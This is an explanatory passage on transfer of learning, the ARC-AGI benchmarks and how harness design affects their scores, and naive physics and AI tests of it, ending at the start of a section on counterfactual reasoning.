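Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on learning or doing another. It is positive when the earlier learning helps, as when someone who can drive a car learns to drive a van in an afternoon. It is negative when the earlier learning hinders, as when a British driver in France looks the wrong way at a junction. Transfer is near when the two tasks are similar and far when they are not.

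"Similar" can mean many things, so the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci replaced the single scale from near to far with a taxonomy in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002). One part of it describes what transfers. A person may have learned a fixed procedure or a general principle, the benefit may appear as speed, accuracy or a better choice of method, and the person may or may not have to recognise unaided that the old lesson applies. The other part describes how far the context has changed, on six dimensions. Suppose a pupil learns in a biology lesson to change only one factor at a time in an experiment:

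| Dimension | Nearer transfer | Farther transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Another experiment on plants | Finding out why a cake sank |
| Place | The same classroom | A kitchen at home |
| Time | The same day | A year later |
| Purpose | Another school exercise | A cake for guests |
| Company | Alone both times | Alone, then with family |
| Format | On paper both times | On paper, then by hand |

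A transfer task can be far from the original on one dimension and near on the rest. Gick and Holyoak's students had to apply the solution from a military story to a medical problem. The subject differed, but the session and format were the same, and most students still needed a hint.

Transfer can occur with or without analogy. A typist who moves to a new keyboard benefits from old finger movements without matching any relations between the two keyboards. Analogy can also occur without any earlier learning, as when someone reads the source story for the first time alongside the target problem.

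Transfer is hard to distinguish from the effects of broad prior training. A language model may answer a question about tax law well on its first attempt because it has learned to reason about rules in general, or because its training data contained thousands of questions about tax law. Only the first would be far transfer. Testers who don't know what a model was trained on can't tell how much a task differs from its training data, so they have to control the training or invent tasks that nobody has seen before.

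### How much people transfer

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained a few people to estimate the areas of paper rectangles. The trainees became much more accurate, but improved far less on larger rectangles and on other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice in one mental function rarely improves another to the same extent, and helps only as far as the two have elements in common. This weakened the case for teaching Latin in schools to train the mind in general.

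Later evidence mostly supports this. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Giovanni Sala and colleagues combined earlier reviews of programmes such as memory exercises, video games and music lessons. People got better at tasks like those they had practised, but the benefit for very different abilities was about zero once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and unpublished weak results.

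Extended education seems to have broader effects. Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett found in 1988 that graduate training in psychology or medicine improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday events, while training in chemistry did not. This is farther transfer than most laboratory studies have found, but the training took years, and the students practised that kind of reasoning throughout.

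People are general mainly because they can learn chemistry when they need to, starting from everyday knowledge and with relatively little practice. They don't become good at chemistry by practising chess, so it would be a mistake to require this of a general AI system.

### Head start, speed and final level

Transfer can be measured in three ways on the new task. The head start is the difference in first-attempt performance between learners with and without the earlier training. Trials to criterion is the amount of practice a learner needs to reach a fixed standard, and the final level is the performance at which improvement stops. Earlier training can help on one measure and hurt on another. A tennis player usually begins badminton ahead of a complete novice, but may end up behind if they never lose the habit of keeping a stiff wrist.

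In this invented example, the standard is 90% correct on task B:

| Earlier experience | Trials needed on task B |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Unrelated practice | 900 |
| Task A | 400 |

Practice on task A saves 600 trials, but unrelated practice saves 100, perhaps because any practice teaches the learner how the controls work and when to expect feedback. Only the other 500 can be due to what task A in particular teaches. The tester needs the middle row to make this distinction. If unrelated practice had also brought the figure down to 400, none of the saving would be due to the content of task A, even though the first and last rows would be the same.

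For this comparison to work, the unrelated practice has to last as long as task A and use the same format. The tester should also report how much practice task A took. If it took 800 trials, a learner who wanted only to master task B would have done better to start with B.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, with its definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, turns these concerns into a formula. Leaving out an average over different courses of practice, each task on which a system reaches the required skill contributes

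value of the task × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in question. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the practice examples do not reveal. Priors are the share that the system already had when it started, and experience is the useful information it took in while practising. Suppose two learners master a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5, their scores are 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 and 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1.

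Nobody can calculate the quantities in Chollet's formula for a real system, because he defines them by the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and no general method can find that length. The formula is more useful as advice to test designers, who should choose tasks that need little prior knowledge, allow little practice and differ from anything the system has encountered.

Chollet's measure of intelligence also treats transfer in a way that may seem odd. A learner who has mastered task A needs fewer trials to learn task B, but whatever A taught about B counts as prior knowledge and is added back to the denominator. Someone who wants a useful system will welcome transfer from any source, whereas Chollet wants to know how much a system can do beyond what it brought with it.

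### From coloured grids to games

Chollet published a test along with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1). The solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, as in the later ConceptARC. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. The harder ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. People spend about 300 seconds on one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the original. The best competition score was 24% in 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 91.25% a year later.

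Some of the progress on these grids may have come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions, millions of times. The foundation suspects that this happened, whether by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

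ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games rely only on what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as objects, simple geometry and the idea that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols.

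The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another. In practice, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This limits how much a player can use what it learned in one game to play another, so most of the transfer that matters here is between levels of the same game. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test models over the internet, and 55 are fully private and used for competitions.

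### The human testers and the score

The foundation invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where they tried 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and the designers considered a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that each game was solved by some of the people who tried it, not that a typical person solves them all.

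The score, called relative human action efficiency, depends on how many actions a player takes. For each completed level:

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. A model's score is the baseline divided by its own number of actions, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Exploratory actions count as much as those that make progress, so squaring heavily penalizes trial and error.

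Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, for a total of 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first two levels, scores 25% on the third because it needs twice as many actions, and gets no further. Its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25%) ÷ 15 = 25%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 6 ÷ 15, or 40%. The final result is the average over all games.

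A score of 100% is a higher standard than it sounds, because the baseline excludes everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. However, the score favours machines by ignoring thinking time and cost. The testers also played about nine games in a session, so they had practised the format by the later games, much like the learners in the middle row of the table for task B.

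### Losing the lesson of the first level

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. Two newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their replays to explain why, and several of the failures were failures of transfer.

In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this mistaken theory to work. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Other failures look like negative transfer from prior training. Faced with a game about combinations of keys, GPT-5.5 decided that it was playing Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its actions on that idea. (ARC Prize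 obtained GPT-5.5's explanations in separate runs that asked for them, not in the runs behind its official score.)

However, the test software put the models at a disadvantage. OpenAI examined the software in July and found that it deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. If a model then fails to carry a rule to the next level, it may never have understood the rule, or it may have lost access to what it understood.

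OpenAI therefore changed two settings to keep the private reasoning between moves and replace deletion with compaction, in which the system condenses a long history and continues from the shorter version. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published a score only for the two changes together, so the contribution of each is unknown. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but ARC Prize soon ran a similar comparison.

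### Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only what the model writes in its visible replies. The other, called the provider adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize repeated the test at six settings of reasoning effort:

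| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes little difference in the adapter but a great deal in the standard harness, where, strangely, no reasoning did better than a little. This is possibly because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% in the bottom row came mostly from how the two harnesses handle long histories, and preserved hidden reasoning is only part of the adapter's advantage.

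With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It tended to record the rules in a compact notation of its own, which may have helped. Once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even after they could finish the games, and brute-force methods still do.

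The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Which score answers which question

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the semi-private games. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the first figure comes from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in under two months.

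The headline of that article is overstated, though. When OpenAI gave Sol the same two kinds of help, it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, so the settings alone don't produce a score near 100%. Astra needed both a harness that preserved its work and much more skill at the games than its predecessor had.

The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. It also tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to pass under these conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. This is closer to how customers use the model and to how people took the test, since they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter's score is better evidence of whether a system can learn a game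 and carry the lesson to the next level, because the standard harness adds note-taking as an auxiliary demand.

A third kind of harness contains strategies for this particular benchmark, so its scores partly reflect the work of the people who wrote it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. This brought GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.35% on the public games, though the team reran the games with low scores at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. The method may be useful elsewhere, but special harnesses can fail to generalise. The ARC Prize Foundation describes one that researchers at Duke University built around three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game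 but left it at 0% on yet another.

The foundation took the 97.1% as proof that models could read the grids well. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) disagrees, arguing that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. Models receive each picture as thousands of numbers, whereas people look at it. The Duke result does not settle this, because its harness let the model process the grids with code, which could have removed the difficulty. Astra's near-perfect scores show that the number format is no longer a barrier for the best models, but the format may have contributed to the low scores in March.

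### After 100%

The newest results come from December 2026. Faisal reports these scores:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Scores with the adapter no longer distinguish the leading models, but scores with the standard harness still do. Smaller systems have also advanced. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an openly available model, no internet access and a single graphics processor. Its agents kept files of reusable programs, confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and nobody trained the model on the test games. Because Frieder designed the system for this competition, its score is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score from an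 unprepared model would be.

ARC Prize does not call Astra's result AGI, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reasons are that the games have a narrow format, rules that never vary by chance, and definite goals. A new job has none of these features. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that the result is impressive and says the key question is how robust the ability is outside such settings. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a model can match people's efficiency without having learned the same abstractions. That difference matters less for a practical capacity, which a system may exercise by any mechanism, unless the model's abstractions fail on new cases.

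Prior training is another reason for caution. The public games had been available for months when Astra came out, and a developer could have trained a model on many imitations of them. Such training is less likely to explain a score of 99.9% because the semi-private games are deliberately different from the public ones, but the score alone can't rule it out.

The score also does not isolate transfer, because it depends on exploring, guessing the goal and planning as well. A direct test would use the design of the task B example and split fresh runs of a model into three groups. The first group would start at the fourth level of a game. The second would play three levels of an unrelated game before that level, and the third would play the game's own first three levels before it. If the third group needed far fewer actions on the fourth level than the second, the model would have carried over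 something specific to the game.

ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

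## Naive physics, or everyday expectations about objects

Someone clearing a table knows that soup will spill from a bowl carried too fast, that large plates stacked on small ones will wobble, and that a fork pushed off the edge will fall. This working knowledge is called naive physics. It differs from textbook physics, which people learn in lessons and write as equations. It also differs from the explanations people give when asked how things move, which are often wrong, though a waiter with mistaken ideas about momentum can still carry soup without spilling it.

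In 1978 the AI researcher Patrick Hayes proposed writing this knowledge down in formal logic. His "Naive Physics Manifesto" called for a large set of linked statements that would cover a significant part of everyday life, including liquids. One rule might be that if an open cup tips far enough, some of the liquid spills out. Hayes wanted to describe what people expect, whether or not it is true. Most people are surprised by their first siphon, for example, because water doesn't normally climb over the rim of a tank by itself. A robot whose theory of liquids matched people's expectations would correctly predict that a towel soaks up a spill, but it would also predict that a siphon can't work.

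Liquids turned out to be harder to formalise than Hayes had expected, and later researchers mostly wrote theories of narrower subjects, such as carrying and pouring. Logic works well for drawing conclusions from partial information. For example, we can infer that a sealed bottle still holds its water after someone carries it to the next room, without knowing the bottle's shape. But rules that justify the right conclusion don't show how people reach it.

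### The curved tube and the pendulum

The best-known evidence of mistaken explanations comes from *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces* (McCloskey, Caramazza and Green, 1980), in which university students drew the paths of moving objects, such as a ball shooting out of a curved tube that lies flat. The ball travels straight once it leaves the tube, because nothing pushes it sideways any more, but many students drew a path that kept curving. Over half of the students made striking errors, including many who had taken physics courses. Their answers resemble the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries an internal force that keeps it on its course.

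People do not apply this theory consistently. Jennings and Davies (2017), in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, describe an earlier study in which people correctly predicted that water would leave a coiled hose in a straight line, but wrongly predicted the path of the ball leaving the tube. People's answers also don't improve steadily with age. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, found that preschoolers did as well as college students on the tube problem, while school-aged children did worse.

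Jennings and Davies also built a real tube. Students who reached for the ball as it came out were more accurate than students who drew its path. However, the students who reached could see the ball emerge, so they may not have needed to predict anything.

A pendulum experiment avoids this problem. In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul showed students a ball swinging on a cord on a screen. In one task, the students moved a bucket to catch the ball after a knife cut the cord. In another, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut. The software hid the falling ball in both tasks, so the students had to predict where it would land. They then drew the ball's path on paper. The catches and releases of the 32 students in the analysis fitted the correct laws of motion, allowing for some uncertainty about what they had seen, but their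 drawings did not. In a second experiment, people watched the pendulum before drawing, which improved their idea of its speed but not their grasp of the physics.

A person can therefore have accurate working knowledge of an event and still explain it wrongly. A test that relies on drawings or explanations will underestimate what people can do.

### Core knowledge, simulation and learned prediction

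Psychologists disagree about where these expectations come from. Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge holds that people are born with, or develop very early, specialised systems for representing objects and a few other things. The main evidence is how early the expectations appear. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which infants kept track of hidden objects at 3.5 months, and noticed before six months when one solid object passed through another. Infants that young can't have learned much by handling things, but they have been watching the world for months, so their knowledge is not necessarily innate.

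In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people use what they know about objects to run an approximate simulation in their heads, like the physics engine of a video game. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, a person would imagine it several times with the blocks in slightly different positions, because nobody sees their positions exactly. If the tower fell in seven out of ten imagined runs, the person would think it would probably fall.

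The same idea explains the catches in the pendulum experiment. Suppose the cord breaks at the lowest point of the swing, when the ball is moving horizontally at 2 metres per second, and the bucket is 1.25 metres below. The two equations are:

distance fallen = ½ × gravity × time²

distance travelled sideways = speed × time

With gravity at about 10 metres per second squared, the fall takes half a second and the ball lands 1 metre to the side. Someone who misjudges the speed by 10% will put the bucket 10 centimetres off, even with a perfect understanding of the physics. Smith and colleagues model the catches this way, combining correct physical laws with noisy perception.

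Simulation can't explain all skilled behaviour, though. A baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the ball seems to travel in a straight line at a steady speed, without working out where it will land. Jennings and Davies cite a virtual-reality study in which fielders caught balls whose paths broke the laws of physics. An accurate physics simulation would not have predicted those paths, so the fielders were probably adjusting as they ran.

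A third possibility is that a general learning system acquires these expectations by predicting what it will see next. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues tested this in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) with V-JEPA, a neural network from Meta. V-JEPA learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, without being told what an object is. It predicts a compressed description (a representation) of the hidden parts rather than every pixel, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as the flicker of leaves. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video could still tell possible events from impossible ones more than 70% of the time for every property in the main test.

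Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system does not need built-in core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. This is reasonable for networks, but it doesn't show how infants learn. During training, the network processed the equivalent of 30 years of video by going through the same 128 hours about 2,000 times. Researchers have also reported that chicks have expectations about objects. Chicks are a better test of innateness than infants because an experimenter can control everything a chick sees after it hatches.

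These theories are partly compatible. Core knowledge tries to explain where expectations about objects come from, and simulation how the mind produces them, so a mental simulator could be innate, learned or a mixture of the two.

### Measuring surprise

The experiment in which infants stared longer at floating objects was a violation-of-expectation test. In such tests, psychologists show an infant a possible event and a similar impossible one, and treat longer looking at the impossible one as a sign of surprise. Infants also look longer at things that are merely new or interesting, so experimenters usually let them get used to the scene first.

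For a network that predicts video, researchers replace looking time with prediction error. The network sees the first few frames and predicts the representation of the next ones. Its surprise is the size of the difference between that prediction and the representation of what actually happens. Researchers average this over the video and compare two matched videos:

score = surprise at the impossible video − surprise at the possible video

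A positive score counts as correct, and guessing gives 50%.

One example is object permanence, the principle that things continue to exist when hidden. A screen rises in front of a ball or an empty stage, then drops. Each of these two beginnings is paired with each of two endings, making four videos. The table gives invented surprise values for a network that keeps track of the ball and for one that finds any visible ball hard to predict.

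| Before the screen rises | After it drops | Possible? | Network that tracks the ball | Network that reacts to any ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Yes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Ball | Nothing | No | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | Nothing | Yes | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | Ball | No | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The tracking network scores 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08 when the ball is there at the start and 0.62 − 0.45 = 0.17 when it isn't, so it gets both pairs right. The other network scores −0.10 and 0.10, so it gets only one pair right, which is no better than guessing. If the test had used only the last two videos, this network would have seemed to understand object permanence. *IntPhys* (2018), the benchmark that introduced this design for AI, compares the possible videos in each set with the impossible ones as a group, which would give the second network a tie.

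*IntPhys* also has a harder measure, which compares possible and impossible videos across the whole test. Matched pairs are easier because the two videos show otherwise similar scenes. In Garrido and colleagues' data on object permanence, V-JEPA's average surprise was 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, a gap smaller than the usual variation between videos. Using each video's most surprising moment instead of its average widened the gap, with scores of 0.61 for impossible videos and 0.58 for possible ones.

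### From PLATO to IntPhys 2

In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind built PLATO, a network that learned physical expectations from simple animated videos. It relied on outlines supplied by its developers to divide each picture into objects, so it was a compromise between built-in core knowledge and learning.

V-JEPA did not need the outlines. It identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, 66% from the GRASP benchmark and 62% from InfLevel-lab, a benchmark that uses real footage. A network that predicted pixels and two multimodal language models (language models that also accept images or video) did little better than untrained networks. The language models were at a slight disadvantage because they had to answer in words. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes replied that both videos were plausible, which Garrido and colleagues counted as an error. V-JEPA did well on object permanence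 and constancy of shape, but was close to chance on solidity and collisions, where objects affect each other.

V-JEPA's score fell from 98% to 54% on the more realistic scenes in *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). The test has 1,416 videos with detailed backgrounds, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. The videos cover permanence, solidity, continuity (objects don't jump from place to place) and immutability (they don't change shape or structure). The best model, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6%, while people scored 96.4%. On a separate set whose answers are not public, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and people scored 92.4%.

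The true gap is probably larger, because the people judged one video at a time, whereas V-JEPA 2 had the easier job of comparing pairs, and Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result over several settings. But part of the gap may come from limited memory. If a model no longer retains information about a ball, its prediction error won't rise when the ball fails to reappear, even if it has learned that objects persist.

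In *PhysTrace*, Yoo, Jung and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the memory explanation. Their method divides a video into two-second windows. For each window, a language model uses a running list of earlier events to describe what the window should contain. A second model measures how well the description matches the window. The impossible video in a pair should contain the worst mismatch.

| Model | Asked directly | Expectations tracked |
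|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 53.5% | 67.2% |

The columns are not quite comparable, because the models judged single videos when asked directly and the tracking method compares pairs. But when Yoo and colleagues kept the pairs and removed the list of earlier events, Qwen's score fell from 67.2% to 50.4%, so the improvement depended on the list. Even with the list, the models scored far below people, so forgetting is probably not the only problem. Yoo and colleagues also found that the "possible" and "impossible" videos were identical in seven of the benchmark's 506 main pairs, too few to affect the comparison much.

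Newer models can do well when the violation is easier to see. *RoboProbe* (2026) tested Gemini 4 Argon on robot videos, giving it 16 frames from each and asking whether an object had appeared from nowhere or been duplicated. If one video with such an error and one without are picked at random, the model rates the faulty one as more suspicious about 92% of the time. IntPhys 2 is harder in one respect, because every scene hides the object at some point.

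### Surprise at the wrong thing

Prediction error can also be high for reasons unrelated to physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* with simulated videos of a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or a gap. On reaching the platform or gap, the sphere either stopped or kept falling.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
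|---|---|---|
| **Solid platform** | Possible | Impossible |
| **Gap** | Impossible | Possible |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, in both rows. The error followed the motion, so the model appeared to understand the gap but not the platform. Hristov and colleagues also classified a video as impossible if its error exceeded a fixed threshold. This misclassified about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the sphere landed normally on the platform.

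The prediction error can also come from the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible. They tested a V-JEPA model early in its training on videos from cameras worn on young children's heads. The usual score for the whole picture was right on 66 of 150 pairs, which is below chance. In 19 of those 66, the model's prediction error at the place where the violation happened was lower for the impossible video, and differences elsewhere produced the correct answer. In another 24 pairs, the score was right at the marked place but wrong for the whole picture.

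These results weaken but do not refute the case that V-JEPA's high scores reflect an understanding of physics. The networks may contain physical information that doesn't show up in the error. When Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's internal representations, it separated possible from impossible events in new IntPhys 2 scenes 57.9% of the time, which is slightly better than chance.

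### Words, predictions and actions

Noticing an impossible event is only one use of naive physics. Suppose a ball is rolling towards a gap in a wall. A tester could use this scene in four ways, each of which requires a different ability in addition to naive physics.

| Test | Task | Another reason to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in words | Say whether the ball will fit through | Misjudging the widths in the picture |
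| Noticing impossibility | Be more surprised when the ball passes through a gap that is too narrow | Reacting to the motion itself |
| Predicting the outcome | Produce the next two seconds of video | Drawing the scene badly |
| Acting | Push the ball so that it goes through | Poor control of the arm |

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests the first of these. Guo and colleagues asked 25 models 522 questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones. On the physical and spatial questions, GPT-6 Astra was right 53.6% of the time and people 94.9%. The human score is high partly because Guo and colleagues kept only questions on which their reviewers agreed. Across all subjects, they attributed 53% of the models' failures to misreading what was visible and only 5% to faulty reasoning, so a control question about which of two widths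 is larger would be useful.

To test prediction, Zhang and colleagues showed video generators the first half of an animation and had them produce the rest. For example, a ball passes behind a screen and should come out on the other side, or boxes change places and each should still contain the same object. People then chose the better of two results. The researchers' own model, trained on such animations, came first among the four that directly continue a video. But people only compared the models with each other, so the winner could still get the physics wrong much of the time.

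A video can look good and still contain such errors. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) checked videos by asking separate questions about their content. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.95 out of 1 for showing the right objects but 0.69 for physics, and Google's Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. *PVBench* (2026) tested six other generators and found that some of those with the best visual quality ranked lower on physical plausibility.

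Acting is different because the system must find a cause that produces the result it wants. In PHYRE, a set of puzzles from 2019, the player adds one or two balls to a flat simulated scene and then watches what happens. The goal might be to make a green ball touch a blue one. The Virtual Tools game gives the player three objects and lets them drop one into the scene. Hi-Phy uses the video game Angry Birds, with tasks that range from a single impact to combinations of rolling, falling and sliding. In all these tests, the tester should limit the number of attempts, so that trial and error isn't enough, and include unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. (Questions about what would have happened without the ball belong to causal reasoning.)

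Robots can use a prediction network to act. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicts the result of many possible movements, carries out the start of the most promising one, looks again and repeats. Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 further on robot videos and used this method to make robot arms pick up and place objects. The method worked despite V-JEPA 2's near-chance score on IntPhys 2, probably because looking again after each movement corrects small errors, and the object usually stays in view. Hristov and colleagues tested three other networks that take actions as input. When they gave the networks the reverse of the robot's actual movement, prediction errors rose, so the networks were using the action information. But changing the colours in the scene also raised the errors.

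People, too, can pass one kind of test and fail another. In 2000 Bruce Hood, Susan Carey and Sandeep Prasada reported that two-year-olds often searched for a dropped ball beneath a solid shelf that would have stopped it, although much younger infants look longer when one solid object passes through another. The two-year-olds may have been unable to use their expectation to plan a search, or the infants' looking may have required a weaker kind of knowledge. If an AI system will handle objects, only a test of acting shows directly whether it can use what it expects. Evaluations of a system that only gives advice could rely more on the other three kinds of test. Whether a system without a body needs this capacity at all is a separate question.

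## Counterfactual and modal reasoning

Someone who sees a cup slide off a tilting table can predict that it will fall. Afterwards, they can also reason about things they did not see, using a counterfactual such as "it would have stayed put if nobody had tilted the table" or a modal claim such as "it may have cracked." To reason about either kind of claim, a system has to consider situations other than the one it knows to be actual.

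### Possible worlds

Philosophers describe these situations as possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) defines a claim as possible if it is true in at least one possible world, and as necessary if it is true in all of them. Everyday modal words work in a similar way, except that only some worlds are relevant:

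might p = p is true in at least one relevant world

must p = p is true in every relevant world

"It might not be raining" is equivalent to "it is not the case that it must be raining", since each is true exactly when it is not raining in at least one relevant possible world.

The kind of possibility determines which worlds are relevant. Suppose a die has landed on 2 under a cup, and the rules of the game forbid players from turning it over.

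| Kind of possibility | Relevant worlds | Before anyone looks | After everyone looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may be so, for all one knows (epistemic) | Those the players' evidence does not rule out | "It may be a 6" is true | Now false |
| What could have been (metaphysical) | All the ways things could have gone | "It could have been a 6" is true | Still true |
| What is permitted (deontic) | Those in which everyone obeys the rules | "Players may turn it over" is false | Still false |

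Looking at a rolled die changes what the players know but not what could have happened. Something can also be impossible even though nobody knows enough to rule it out. Before chemists had measured gold's atomic number, it might have been 78 for all anyone knew. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that it could not have been, because a substance with another atomic number would not be gold. A test of modal reasoning can distinguish what might be true, given what someone knows, from what could have been true, even though some philosophers think a single kind of possibility can explain such cases.

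"Cannot" is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that something is physically impossible or only that a rule forbids it. Nothing can travel faster than light, but a chess player who "cannot" castle out of check is still physically able to move the pieces that way. A self-driving car that treated running a red light as physically impossible would not prepare for drivers who do it.

### The closest worlds

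Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known account of counterfactuals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. As Kment states it in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, "if p had been so, q would have been so" is true if q is true in all the closest worlds where p is true. The closest worlds are those most similar to the actual world, after weighing different respects of similarity against each other.

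A dry match lies unstruck in a room with oxygen. In the closest worlds where someone strikes it, the match is still dry and the room still has oxygen, so it lights. "If someone had struck it, it would have lit" is therefore true. But "If someone had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false, because the match doesn't light in the closest worlds where that happens. Adding a condition can therefore make a true counterfactual false. This couldn't happen if the original claim were about every world where someone strikes the match, since those already include worlds without oxygen.

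The hard part of answering a counterfactual question is deciding which similarities to the actual world matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses Willard Quine's example of Julius Caesar commanding an army in the Korean War. Would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? People discussing his ruthlessness may say the bomb, imagining him with modern weapons, while people discussing his weapons may say catapults. The historical facts don't make either imagined world closer to the actual one, so the answer depends on the purpose of the conversation. A tester who asks such questions has to specify what stays the same or accept more than one answer.

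### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach makes this explicit with a causal model, a set of equations for how each thing depends on others. Suppose a plant's growth follows this equation:

Y = 2X + U

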